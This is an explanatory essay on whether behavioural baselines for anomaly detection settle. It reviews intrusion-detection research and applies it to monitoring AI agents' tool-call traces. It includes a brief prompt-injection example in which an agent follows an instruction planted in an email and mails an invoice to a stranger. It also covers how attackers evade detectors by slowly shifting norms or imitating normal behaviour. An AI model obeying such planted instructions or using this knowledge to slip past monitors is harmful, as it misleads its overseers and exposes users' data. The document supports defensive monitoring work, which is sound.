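# When normal behaviour never settles: the limits of behavioural baselines for AI agents

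## What a behavioural baseline is and what it means for one to settle

Anomaly detection looks for misuse of a computer system without knowing in advance what the misuse will look like. Software records what a subject (a program, person, network or AI agent) does in ordinary use, builds a model of that behaviour, called a baseline, and raises an alert when later behaviour departs from it. The usual alternative, signature detection, checks for matches against a list of known signs of attack, such as the file name of a particular piece of malware.

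Signatures work well against known attacks. Axelsson explained in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that anomaly detection might also catch new attacks and people who abuse their legitimate access, a kind of misuse that is hard to write down as a rule. Neither method is new. NIST, the US standards institute, published its guide to the field, Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, in February 2007, and later retired a 2012 draft revision that was never finalised.

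A detector of this kind takes four steps to build and run:

1. Collect records of normal behaviour over a training period, typically days or weeks. Any attack that happens during this period becomes part of "normal".
2. Build the baseline. It can be as simple as a list of every pattern seen, or it can hold averages and spreads, such as how many files a user opens in an hour.
3. Score new behaviour by its distance from the baseline, for example by the share of its patterns that are missing from the list.
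4. Set a threshold, and raise an alert for every score above it.

With a lower threshold, the detector catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate behaviour. Its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate records that it flags, and its detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags.

### Agents, tool calls and traces

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. For example, a user might ask an office agent to answer a customer's question about the March invoice. The agent searches the mailbox for the customer's message, reads the invoice file, and sends a reply. Each of these steps is a tool call, which is a request to an outside function with a tool name ("read file") and arguments (which file). The ordered record of all three calls is the trace of that run. If a security team collects a few thousand such traces and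 builds a model from them, that model is a baseline for the agent.

The team has to decide how finely to describe the traces, a choice called granularity. It could record only the set of tools used in each run, the tools in order, or the order together with the arguments. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in an incoming email, and the agent follows it and mails the invoice file to a stranger. The trace is still search, read, send, so a baseline of tool order would miss the attack. Only the address in the last call reveals it. But the arguments also differ in nearly every honest run, because every customer has a different address and gets a different reply, so a baseline that includes arguments would make ordinary work look new too.

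### Denning's assumption and its converse

The method rests on an assumption that Dorothy Denning set out in 1987 in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She argued that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage".

In practice, detectors also rely on the converse, that unusual behaviour is probably an attack. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) distinguished the two claims and argued that researchers had inferred the second from the first without checking it. Earlier studies had found many harmless anomalies. A 1990 study of a computer science department's network traced its anomalies to a broadcast storm, a "babbling" machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project, none of them malicious. A 2005 study sorted network anomalies into eight classes,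 only four of which were potentially hostile.

Denning's assumption that misuse looks abnormal can also fail. If an insider has always misused his access, his baseline is full of misuse. SRI, the research institute that developed an early detector called NIDES, described abuse as "normal" for such a person in a set of slides. Attackers can also study a detector, find what it overlooks, and change an attack so that the detector misses it. Gates and Taylor cite experiments in which researchers did this to a detector on a single machine.

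Denning's assumption is about P(abnormal | misuse), the probability that misuse looks abnormal, but a person reading alerts cares about P(misuse | abnormal), the probability that an abnormal event is misuse. The first can be close to 1 while the second is close to 0, and the arithmetic below shows how easily this happens.

### Two conditions for convergence

Before any of this matters, the baseline has to exist as something stable. A baseline has converged when two conditions hold at once:

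- Further normal traces add almost nothing new to it. A graph of patterns learned against traces seen rises steeply at first and then goes flat.
- The patterns it holds are still a small part of everything the subject could do, so that the baseline excludes most possible behaviour.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) set out both conditions in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They built a baseline for the mail program sendmail and found that it met both. They also explained that a flat curve proves little by itself, because a list that contains every possible pattern also stops growing, and no anomaly could be detected with such a list.

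Suppose the office agent has 20 tools, every trace is three calls long, and the baseline is a list of the tool sequences seen so far. There are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible sequences. If the list reaches 40 sequences after 500 traces, and the next 5,000 traces add only one more, the baseline has converged. It holds about half a percent of the possible sequences, so one picked at random would almost certainly not be on the list.

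Suppose instead that the list holds 200 sequences after 500 traces and 1,500 after 5,000. More than a quarter of the legitimate traces in between contained something new. This share is the novelty rate, and here it is far too high. A detector that flags every unfamiliar sequence would raise hundreds of alerts for ordinary office work, and collecting more data has not yet helped. In this first kind of failure, the baseline keeps growing and the alerts never stop.

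A baseline can also fail while producing few alerts. After enough traces, the list might hold 7,900 of the 8,000 possible sequences. The curve is flat and the alerts have nearly stopped, but the detector accepts almost anything. Recording too little detail can be enough to cause this. If the team records only which tools the agent has ever used, the list has at most 20 entries, fills up within days, and then excludes nothing the agent can do. If the team records the full arguments, the list keeps growing because the text of a reply hardly ever repeats.

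False alerts can lead to missed detections. Staff who tire of them mark each flagged trace as normal or raise the threshold, and the detector gradually stops flagging anything. An attacker can also make the detector more permissive. The SRI slides list two ways to defeat a statistical baseline: moving slowly to a new norm and slowly widening the normal range. They add that an impostor can go unnoticed if the real user's habits are already erratic.

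The size of a baseline relative to everything the subject could do depends on what counts as possible. Forrest and colleagues compared theirs with every possible sequence of the operating system's functions. They called the resulting tiny fraction somewhat misleading, because their program was probably incapable of producing many of those sequences. Its code fixed where most calls occurred. An agent that picks its next tool at run time is much less constrained, so the full set of possible sequences is closer to what it could actually do.

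### Why a baseline may fail to settle

A high novelty rate does not reveal its own cause. For an agent there are three candidates, and each calls for a different remedy.

Within-task variability is the difference between runs of the same task. The office agent, asked the same invoice question ten times, may search the mailbox first in seven runs and open the file first in three. It may also repeat a search with different words when the first one returns nothing. More runs will eventually cover all the ways the agent does the task if their number is small, but if it keeps finding new ones, the baseline will not settle even for a single task.

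Between-task variability comes from the work itself. A user might ask an agent to explain an invoice, then book a meeting room, then compare two contracts. Even if the agent did each task the same way every time, a single baseline for the whole agent would keep growing as new kinds of request came in. A task-conditional baseline, which is a separate baseline for each kind of task, could help. However, it requires a way to identify which task the agent is doing, and it doesn't cover tasks that haven't been seen before.

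Drift is a change over time in what is normal. When the company adds a calendar tool, moves its files, or switches the agent to a newer model, a baseline that had settled goes out of date. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that they had made no provision for this. Ten years later, Gates and Taylor complained that researchers in network detection still seldom explained how to retrain a detector, although Denning had already proposed giving recent behaviour more weight. Retraining is also risky, because a baseline that follows legitimate change will also follow an attacker who changes things slowly enough.

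A test can separate variation between runs, differences between tasks, and drift over time. Repeating one task many times on the same day, with the same tools and model, leaves only the variation between runs. Any additional novelty that appears when the tasks change comes from the tasks. Rerunning the old tasks months later shows the drift. For agents that choose their tools to suit the job, the important quantity is how much of the variation the task explains. If the task explains most of it, separate baselines for different tasks may settle even if a common one does not.

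### Why rare attacks make small error rates large

Even a settled baseline can be useless, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day and 10 of them are attacks. A detector that uses the baseline catches 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts are real. At five minutes an alert, reading them all would take about 84 hours of work every day.

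Better detection barely helps. If the detector caught all 10 attacks, the real share would rise only to about 1%. The false-positive rate decides the outcome, as the same example shows with other values:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 9 | 47% |
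| 0.009% | about 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 1 | 9 | 90% |

For half of the alerts to be real, the detector may flag only 9 of the 99,990 legitimate sessions, about 1 in 11,000.

Axelsson made this argument well known in computer security. It is an application of Bayes' theorem. With I for an intrusion and A for an alert,

P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)].

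When P(I) is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false-positive rate, P(A | not I), is also tiny. People tend to ignore the base rate, P(I), when they judge such cases by intuition, which is why this error is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

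Axelsson's security example was a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be genuine. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% would be. If the false-alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, even with perfect detection. Axelsson thought operators would stop trusting the system well before that point. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, but studies of people who supervise power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most operators would stop trusting a device once half its alarms were false.

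Published detectors often had false-alarm rates far above these. The results that Axelsson classed as anomaly detection had rates at least ten times too high for his example. Gates and Taylor found later papers that reported rates of 4% and 14%, and one that described its rate as "only 4.6%". At that rate, 100,000 agent sessions a day would produce about 4,600 false alerts.

The result depends on how common attacks are, and Axelsson admitted that his figure was a guess. Gates and Taylor disputed that network attacks are rare if automated scanning counts as an attack. On one day at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, scanners made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. If 1,000 of the 100,000 agent sessions were attacks, the company would have a more urgent problem than the quality of its alerts, but the 1% detector would work tolerably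 well, with 900 true alerts and 990 false ones.

The unit that the detector scores also matters. If it scores each tool call separately, with a 1% chance of a false alert on each, nearly 10% of legitimate ten-call sessions will set off at least one alert. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is rarely quite true.

This arithmetic shows how little "almost nothing new" must mean in the definition of convergence. If a detector flags every session that contains something absent from the baseline, its false-positive rate is the novelty rate. A curve may look flat on a graph while one new pattern still appears in every hundred sessions, which at 100,000 sessions a day is the 1,009-alert case. For half the alerts to be real, the office agent could do something unfamiliar in no more than about one honest session in 11,000, or the detector would need a way to ignore harmless novelty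 without also missing attacks.

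## Sendmail in 1996: a program whose normal behaviour settled

Sendmail is a program that delivers email on Unix computers. It ran as root, the account with full control of the machine, and by the mid-1990s attackers had several documented ways to exploit it. Forrest and colleagues chose it partly for those attacks and partly because its behaviour was varied enough to make it a fair test. They conjectured that if sendmail had a stable baseline, many other programs with root privileges would have one too.

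They recorded sendmail's system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file, read from it or start another program. They kept the names and order of the calls and discarded the arguments, such as which file sendmail opened. The equivalent for an agent would be a record of the tools it called, in order, without what it passed to them.

### The short-window method

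The method slides a short window along a trace and notes which call follows which, and at what distance. The paper's example uses a window of four calls and this trace:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(The call mmap maps a file into memory, and getrlimit asks how much of some resource the program may use.) The first window covers open, read, mmap, mmap. It adds three entries for "open": read can come one place later, mmap two places later, and mmap three places later. The window then moves along by one call and adds the entries for "read", and so on to the end of the trace. The finished baseline looks like this:

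| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |
| close | | | |

To check a new trace, the detector slides the same window along it and counts the pairs that are missing from the table. Suppose the fourth call changes from mmap to open:

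open, read, mmap, **open**, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Four pairs are now missing from the table: `open` three places after `open`, `open` two places after `read`, `open` directly after `open`, and `getrlimit` two places after `open`.

The trace contains 18 pairs, because each of the first five calls has three followers inside its window, the sixth has two and the seventh has one. In general, a trace of L calls with up to k followers each contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, which here is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18. Changing a single call therefore gives a mismatch rate of 4/18, or 22%.

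The changed trace also contains the sequence mmap, open, open, getrlimit, which never occurred in training. The mmap that starts it causes none of the four mismatches, because each call that follows it in the sequence also appeared at the same distance after an mmap somewhere in the original trace. A table of pairs therefore accepts many sequences that never occurred in training, which considerably affects how fast the table settles.

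### What the experiment found

Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 test messages to exercise sendmail in as many ways as they could think of. The messages ranged from one line to 300,000 bytes and included plain text, compressed and encrypted files, forwarded mail, bounced mail and bursts of up to 20 messages. Together they produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, the baseline contained about 1,500 pairs. It grew quickly over roughly the first 3,000 calls, then almost stopped growing.

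To check that the baseline had not come to include most possible behaviour, Forrest and colleagues estimated its coverage at about 0.00005% of the possible sequences of six calls, given Unix's roughly 180 system calls. That is still some 17 million sequences out of 34 trillion, far more than sendmail ever produced, because the baseline stored pairs of calls, and these can combine into sequences that never occurred. Counted in pairs, the baseline held about 1,500 of a possible 162,000, or a little under 1%, so it excluded most possible behaviour on either count.

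They then compared other traces with the sendmail baseline, again with a window of six:

| Trace | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|
| ftp (file transfer) | 31.5% |
| pine (a mail reader) | 27.6% |
| ping (network test) | 14.2% |
| httpd (web server) | 4.8% |
| Attack: sunsendmailcp | 4.1% |
| Attack: syslog, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Fault: mail forwarded in a circle | 1.8% |
| Two failed attacks | 0.4% and 1.7% |
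| Attack: decode | 0.3% |

Sunsendmailcp abuses a command-line option to append a message to a protected file. The syslog attack makes sendmail log an overlong error message, which overwrites part of the running program with the attacker's code. Decode sends mail to an old alias that unpacks an attachment into a file the attacker chooses. A fourth attack, on the printing program lpr, produced 1.4% mismatches against lpr's own baseline.

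Other programs were easy to tell from sendmail. The attacks were closer to normal, and one of them, decode, produced only 24 mismatches. It was detectable only because normal sendmail traces produced none. If ordinary mail had caused mismatches at a rate of even 0.3%, decode would have been indistinguishable from it.

### Why it settled

Sendmail's code is fixed, and each system call sits at a fixed place in it. Branches and loops change the order in which the program reaches those places, but Forrest and colleagues argued that this need not add much variety to sequences of a few calls.

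Sendmail's job is also narrow. In the experiments, message content, subject line, sender and receiver, the mail program used, queuing and the number of messages had little or no effect on the calls it made. Of the 112 test messages, 90 were sent to test these features. Sendmail handles an invoice and a birthday greeting in much the same way, whereas the office agent's tool calls depend on what the message contains.

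Each program also had its own baseline, specific to its version, its configuration and the site. A single baseline for the whole machine would have let every program do anything that any other program did. In *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, Somayaji (2002), one of the same researchers, reported separate baselines for 528 programs on his home computer. Together these held 34,227 distinct pairs, 38% of which occurred in only one program. The largest baseline, for the web browser Mozilla, held 7,883. The operating system always tracks which program is running, so choosing the right baseline took no guesswork.

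The remaining reason is the short window. The full sequence of calls in a run of a program such as sendmail has probably never been recorded before, but pieces a few calls long recur. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, measured how quickly this advantage fades as the window grows. They trained on 21 days of system calls from named, a program that looks up internet addresses, and tested on the next 12 days. They compared the table of pairs with a stricter baseline that lists every exact sequence seen in the window.

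| Window length | False alarms a day, pairs | False alarms a day, exact sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 34 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 307 |
| 32 | 7.1 | 1,534 |

The program and the days are the same in every row, so whether `named` "settles" depends heavily on how the researcher describes its behaviour. Pairs do better largely because they are more permissive. At a window of six, the exact list held 958 sequences, while the table of pairs would have accepted about 9.4 million. Inoue and Somayaji acknowledged that this leaves more room for an attacker to imitate normal behaviour.

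Forrest and colleagues also named attacks that they expected to miss. In a race-condition attack, the intruder takes a file that a root program has just created, before the program restricts access to it. The program detects no error and makes its usual calls. An intruder who logs in with someone else's password would also go undetected, since no privileged program behaves unusually.

### How much the test design contributed

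The method itself partly explains why normal mail produced zero mismatches. Forrest and colleagues kept generating normal test messages and adding every mismatch to the baseline, so by the end none of those messages could produce one. Their growth curve plots the logs used to build the baseline, not fresh mail. They chose this design because leaving out legitimate variations would have made attacks and false alarms hard to tell apart. They said they still wanted to study a mail server in regular use. The 1996 paper therefore shows that a compact baseline for sendmail exists, but it gives no false-positive rate for real mail.

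Somayaji, who co-wrote the paper, later criticised constructed tests because it is surprisingly hard to exercise everything a program normally does. The network, the file system and other programs all affect it, and two apparently identical runs often differ. He also objected that a constructed test doesn't show how often each kind of behaviour occurs, so if the test leaves something out, nobody can tell whether the omission will cause one false alarm a year or fifty a day.

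### Live printing at two universities

Two years later, for *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected data outside the laboratory. They recorded the printing program lpr on 77 computers at MIT for two weeks (2,766 print jobs) and on one computer at the University of New Mexico for 13 weeks (1,234 jobs). This time they used exact sequences of ten system calls.

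The baselines levelled off again. MIT's grew quickly at first, but very little after about 1,000 jobs. Real use was more varied than the print jobs the researchers had constructed, which produced only 198 sequences, compared with 876 at MIT and 569 at New Mexico. Behaviour also differed between the two sites. When the team compared them using shorter sequences, the sites shared only 141, which was 40% of New Mexico's baseline and 29% of MIT's.

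To estimate false alarms, they trained on 700 randomly chosen MIT jobs and tested on the rest. The detector flagged a sequence only if it differed in enough positions from every sequence in the baseline. They set the threshold just low enough to catch the one lpr attack they had. The detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the training data to 1,400 jobs halved the rate. When they trained on the first 700 jobs in order, as a real installation would, they got six false alarms in the remaining 2,066 jobs, or 0.3%.

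One alarm per 100 jobs is the same 1% rate that overwhelmed the agent company with false alerts in the earlier calculation. A print service with 200 jobs a day would get two alerts a day, which someone can check. The six alarms were also worth checking. Three came from a machine missing a file that lpr needed, so those jobs probably never printed. The other three came from an unusual but harmless way of printing linked files. Hofmeyr and colleagues called the results tentative because they covered only one program and one attack.

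### Every program on a working machine

Somayaji's dissertation was a much harder test. He built pH, an extension to the Linux operating system that used a window of nine calls to keep a table of pairs for every program on a machine. When a program did something unfamiliar, pH slowed it down, and the user could set pH to accept the behaviour.

pH decided automatically when a baseline had settled, because no one could supervise hundreds of them by hand. It compared the total number of calls seen with the number seen up to the last new pair. If a program had made 25 calls and its last new pair came at about the sixth, the ratio was just over 4, and pH provisionally froze the baseline. If no new pair appeared for another week, pH began using the baseline for detection. A new pair during that week cancelled the freeze. This rule tests only the first condition for convergence, not how much the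 baseline excludes.

| Machine | Days | Programs | Baselines in use at the end | User corrections a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somayaji's home computer | 22 | 528 | 30% | 2.5 |
| One person's office computer | 25 | 279 | 26% | 0.4 |
| University mail and web server | 73 | 823 | 13% | 0.6 |
| School web server | 82 | 213 | 29% | 0.2 |

On his home computer Somayaji used looser settings, with a wait of two days and eventually a ratio of 1.5, which made baselines settle sooner but caused more false alarms. Even so, about 70% of the programs had no usable baseline after three weeks and 5.8 billion system calls. The university server did worst, probably because its many users each ran different programs for short periods.

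Many of these programs had not run often enough to settle. All 19 of the daily maintenance scripts settled, since they did the same thing every morning. Of the 38 scripts that run mainly when the computer starts up or shuts down, only two did. Most of the others would presumably have settled with more running time.

Other programs ran constantly and still kept producing new patterns. Mozilla made 387 million calls and never qualified, and neither did the text editor Emacs. The office suite StarOffice made only 73,341 calls, yet those contained 5,797 different pairs. VMWare, which runs a whole second operating system inside a window, had fewer pairs than that and settled near the end of the three weeks, after some 117 million calls. Somayaji explained the difference by how the patterns are distributed. If a program has a few patterns and repeats them often, a short record will contain them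 all. If it has many patterns of similar frequency, it takes far longer to see each of them once. (Entropy, the subject of the next section, puts a number on this.)

Some slow programs did eventually settle. pH first accepted a baseline for the X server, which draws everything on a Linux screen, too early. False alarms began six and a half hours later, and pH withdrew the baseline after about two days of them. In a later trial that lasted months, the X server settled with 5,551 pairs. It made more than a billion system calls over the next ten days, and only one was anomalous. A complicated program can therefore have a very stable baseline, but it may take months to establish.

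Baselines could become outdated when software changed. When Somayaji bought a printer, its software required a new version of the C library, a collection of code that nearly every program on the machine uses. Almost every program started to look abnormal at once, and he had to cancel every baseline. But security updates usually caused no alarms, because the makers of his Linux distribution kept changes to the code as small as possible.

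### Long traces and diverse behaviour

The studies so far show that short pieces of a program's behaviour settle. In *Unearthing Stealthy Program Attacks Buried in Extremely Long Execution Paths*, Shu, Yao and Ramakrishnan (2015) looked at attacks in which every short piece is normal. In one example, the target is sshd, a program that handles remote logins. The attacker enters a wrong password but overwrites the variable that records whether the login succeeded. The program handles the failed password and then opens a session, both of which it often does, but the combination is abnormal.

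In the trace, 36 function calls separate the two giveaway points, so an exact-sequence detector needs a window of at least 37 to cover both. Shu and colleagues tried such a detector, and its false-positive rate was 6.47%. The training data this kind of detector needs grows exponentially with window length.

They also identified a problem that more data would not solve, which they called behaviour diversity. A program performs whole functions over thousands of calls, and two legitimate runs that do different things can differ more from each other than a legitimate run differs from an attack. A single boundary loose enough to include all the normal runs will also include the attack.

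To remedy this, they sorted the normal runs into clusters by which calls occurred together, then modelled each cluster separately. The runs of sshd fell into 6 clusters. Sendmail had looked uniform in windows of six calls, but longer stretches recorded on a public mail server, averaging 1,134 system calls, fell into 20 clusters. The clustered detector caught all 800 simulated login attacks with a false-positive rate below 0.01%. That is about the rate the agent company needed, but the test used only 4,800 scripted normal runs of sshd, too few to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 with much confidence.

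The clusters work rather like task-conditional baselines, except that the detector infers the kind of task from the trace. It raises an alarm for any new run that fits none of the clusters, even a legitimate one. When a cluster had too few runs to train a model of how often each call should occur, Shu and colleagues let any run that matched it pass, accepting that they would miss some attacks.

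## Measuring regularity before building a detector

Somayaji had to run pH for weeks to find out which programs on a machine would settle. Two slightly earlier studies tried to answer that kind of question in advance by measuring how regular the recorded behaviour was. *Benchmarking Anomaly-Based Detection Systems* (Maxion and Tan, 2000) tested whether regularity affects how well a detector performs. *Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection* (Lee and Xiang, 2001) used measures of regularity to decide how to build detectors for a real program and a simulated network. Both studies used entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory.

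### Entropy, with and without context

Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to record which of several possible events occurred. If event x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log2(1/p(x)).

If the office agent makes four tool calls and all are searches, the only event has probability 1 and the entropy is 0 bits. If two are searches, one is a read and one is a send, the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. If all four are different, it is 2 bits. Lee and Xiang preferred low-entropy data because events that have recurred often will probably recur again.

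Entropy takes no account of order. Suppose an agent endlessly repeats search, read, reply, file. Each call makes up a quarter of the record, so the entropy is 2 bits, yet anyone who knows the last call can predict the next one with certainty. Conditional entropy captures this. It is the uncertainty that remains about an event X once its context Y is known:

H(X | Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log2(1/p(x | y)).

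Here are four events, each with the call that came before it:

| Previous call | Next call |
|---|---|
| search | read |
| search | send |
| read | send |
| read | send |

After a search, the next call is equally likely to be a read or a send, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After a read, it is always a send, which is 0 bits. Half of the events fall under each case, so the conditional entropy is 0.5 bits. Without the context, the next calls are one read and three sends, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing the previous call therefore removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty, a reduction called information gain.

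Relative conditional entropy compares two datasets. With p for the probabilities in fresh data and q for those in the training data, it is

D = Σ p(x, y) · log2(p(x | y) / q(x | y)).

Suppose that in training, half the searches led to a read and half to a send. In the fresh data, four events follow a search: three reads and one send. Then D = ¾ × log2(0.75/0.5) + ¼ × log2(0.25/0.5), or about 0.19 bits. If the proportions had stayed the same, D would be 0. If one of the four events had been a "delete", which never followed a search in training, q for that event would be 0 and D would be infinite. Lee and Xiang define the measure only for two datasets with the same possible events, so new behaviour needs to be counted separately.

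### Testing a detector on data of known regularity

Maxion and Tan used conditional entropy to measure regularity, and generated artificial data so that they could control how regular it was. They ran an anomaly detector on a benchmark of 165 datasets, and the detector's performance changed with the regularity of the data. Lee and Xiang concluded from this that installing the same detector in very different environments, as was common practice, might be a mistake.

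The detector was probabilistic, meaning that it flagged events that were unlikely, so it would depend on regularity. If one call nearly always follows another, any exception has a very low probability and stands out. If eight calls are equally likely to come next, each has a probability of only 1 in 8, and a threshold that flags everything less likely than 1 in 5 would flag all of them. Lowering the threshold stops the false alarms but also lets more real anomalies through.

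Stide, a descendant of the detector that Forrest and colleagues built for sendmail, works differently because it keeps a plain list of sequences. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) tested it on eleven pairs of training and test data, generated from tables of the probability that one symbol follows another. The pairs ranged from highly regular to completely random, but all used the same symbols and the same amount of data. Into each test stream they inserted one symbol that never occurred in training. Stide caught it every time and raised no false alarms, even on the random data.

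This result is less reassuring than it looks. Tan and Maxion made sure that the normal test data contained no sequences missing from the training data, so false alarms were impossible. They did this to isolate the effect of regularity from the effect of new sequences, but in ordinary use irregular behaviour tends to keep producing sequences that nobody has recorded. The inserted anomaly was also the easiest kind to detect. Stide used a window of two, and a long enough random stream contains every possible pair of known symbols, so Stide's list would accept any rearrangement of those symbols, which is the permissive failure described earlier.

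### Predicting sendmail's next call

Lee and Xiang applied the measures to the sendmail traces that Forrest and colleagues had collected. They cut the traces into sequences of n system calls and measured how much uncertainty remained about the last call once the preceding n − 1 were known. They did this for every n from 3 to 19, for five kinds of normal sendmail run separately and for all of them together.

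They then used RIPPER, a program that learns classification rules, to predict the last call of each sequence from the ones before it. Its misclassification rate is the percentage of predictions it gets wrong. On the training data, this rate and the conditional entropy fell together as the sequences grew longer. Conditional entropy was already very small by a length of 6 or 7, close to the length of 6 that Forrest and colleagues had found by trial and error.

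Lee and Xiang had held back the last normal traces of each kind for testing. RIPPER made many more errors on attack traces than on these, and beyond length 6 the two groups of error rates no longer overlapped. Lee and Xiang therefore proposed raising an alarm when the error rate for a whole trace is high, rather than whenever a single prediction fails. Such a detector can tolerate an occasional unfamiliar call in a normal run, unlike one that flags every new pattern.

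Measuring entropy takes far less work than building and testing a detector for every possible sequence length. Lee and Xiang also found that the computation needed rose in proportion to sequence length. They estimated accuracy as one minus the conditional entropy, divided that by the amount of computation, and got a curve with the same trend as the one based on measured accuracy. The estimate only makes sense for very regular data, because conditional entropy can exceed one bit, which would make the estimated accuracy negative.

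A single window length may not suit every point in a program. *Modeling System Calls for IDS* used entropy to choose the window, and found that sequences whose length varied with the context outperformed traditional methods.

### Adding the names of files

The sendmail traces held only the names of the system calls. Lee and Xiang wanted to know whether recording what each call acted on would help, the same question of granularity that came up with the office agent's arguments. They took a week of sendmail audit records from a 1999 test of intrusion detectors, run for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each record listed the system call and details such as its arguments and the name of the object it accessed, usually a file.

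The full file names were useless because many belonged to temporary files and hardly ever recurred. Lee and Xiang replaced each one with "system", "user" or "other", depending on the file's directory. They tried attaching this label to the call and adding it to the sequence as a separate item. Both versions had slightly lower conditional entropy than the calls alone, and RIPPER made slightly fewer errors on them. The version with separate items did best. However, the calls alone gave a better trade-off between accuracy and processing.

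The advantage of the separate items may partly come from the way the average is taken. Suppose that predicting the next call leaves 0.4 bits of uncertainty and predicting its label leaves 0.2. The easier label predictions lower the average to 0.3 bits per item, although each call and its label together leave 0.6. The week's records also contained no attacks on sendmail, so the experiment can't show whether the labels would help to catch one.

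Relative conditional entropy between the training and test data did correctly indicate which of the two models would transfer badly. It was much higher for incoming mail than for outgoing mail. RIPPER made clearly more errors on the test data than on the training data for incoming mail, but there was no such gap for outgoing mail.

Wressnegger, Schwenk and colleagues (2013), in *A Close Look on n-Grams in Intrusion Detection*, give a clearer example of how unrestricted names affect a baseline. They recorded the behaviour of JavaScript, the code that runs inside web pages, at 230,000 addresses drawn from a list of the most visited sites. They then measured what share of the three-item sequences in each harmless page had not appeared before. The share levelled off at 5–10% because programmers can invent any variable name or piece of text they like. When they instead analysed the code itself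 and replaced such names with general labels, the share quickly fell to about zero.

Labels can also be too general. Wressnegger and colleagues warn that too much simplification may make harmless and malicious behaviour look the same. For the office agent, a useful compromise might be to replace each email address with "the customer who wrote in", "a colleague" or "anyone else", though whoever chooses these labels has to know in advance that the recipient matters. With these labels, ordinary replies would repeat, while an invoice sent to a stranger would still look different.

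### Splitting a network by destination

Lee and Xiang's last case used four days of traffic from the 1998 DARPA test, which simulated a military network with hundreds of computers. Each record listed a connection's source, destination, service (such as email or file transfer), duration, amount of data and whether it succeeded. They removed the attacks and the timestamps, then calculated the entropy of the remaining records. Next they split the records by destination computer and then further by service, and averaged the entropy of the resulting groups.

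| Day | All records together | Split by destination | Split further by service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5.79 bits | 3.13 | 2.60 |
| Tuesday | 6.03 bits | 3.13 | 2.69 |
| Wednesday | 6.84 bits | 3.63 | 3.31 |
| Thursday | 7.38 bits | 2.97 | 2.70 |

An entropy of 7.38 bits is as much uncertainty as a choice among 167 equally likely records. The 2.97 bits left on Thursday after the first split correspond to a choice among about eight. The uncertainty fell even though the network had not changed, because the next connection is easier to predict for one mail server, which mostly receives mail, than for a whole network. Splitting the data conditions on context, as knowing the previous call did in the earlier example. Task-conditional baselines do the same, with the agent's task in place of the destination computer. A later section works through the calculation for these baselines.

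Some of the drop is automatic, however, because the destination is one of the fields in each record and doesn't vary within a group. Suppose that four connections go to computers A and B, each of which receives one web connection and one email connection. The entropy is 2 bits before the split and 1 bit after it, even though knowing the computer doesn't help predict the service. If the average is weighted by group size, splitting by any field in the record lowers the entropy by exactly the entropy of that field. A fairer test measures the entropy of only the other fields. In this example, it is 1 bit both before and after the split. If A received only web connections and B only email, it would fall from 1 bit to 0.

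Lee and Xiang then tested detectors on the split data. The more finely they split it, the fewer errors the models made on new normal connections. Error rates on attacks were much higher and clearly separate. But the results for different splits are not fully comparable, because the models predicted different things. The model for the whole network predicted the destination computer, the models for each computer predicted the service, and the models for each service predicted only whether the connection had gone through normally, which it usually had. Each split therefore made the prediction easier, which must explain some of the improvement.

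They also added summaries of recent traffic, such as the percentage of connections in the past two seconds that went to the same computer. This improved the results on normal test data as well. Conditional entropy tracked the error rate less closely here than it had for sendmail. Lee and Xiang thought this was because the summaries captured the order of connections only approximately.

### When low entropy only means too little data

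Conditional entropy can be misleadingly low for long sequences. If the first n − 1 calls of a sequence appear only once in the training data, there is only one example of what follows them. The estimated probability of that next call is then 1, and its contribution to the conditional entropy is 0. When nearly every prefix is unique, the total is close to 0, which makes the next call look perfectly predictable when the model has only memorised the training data.

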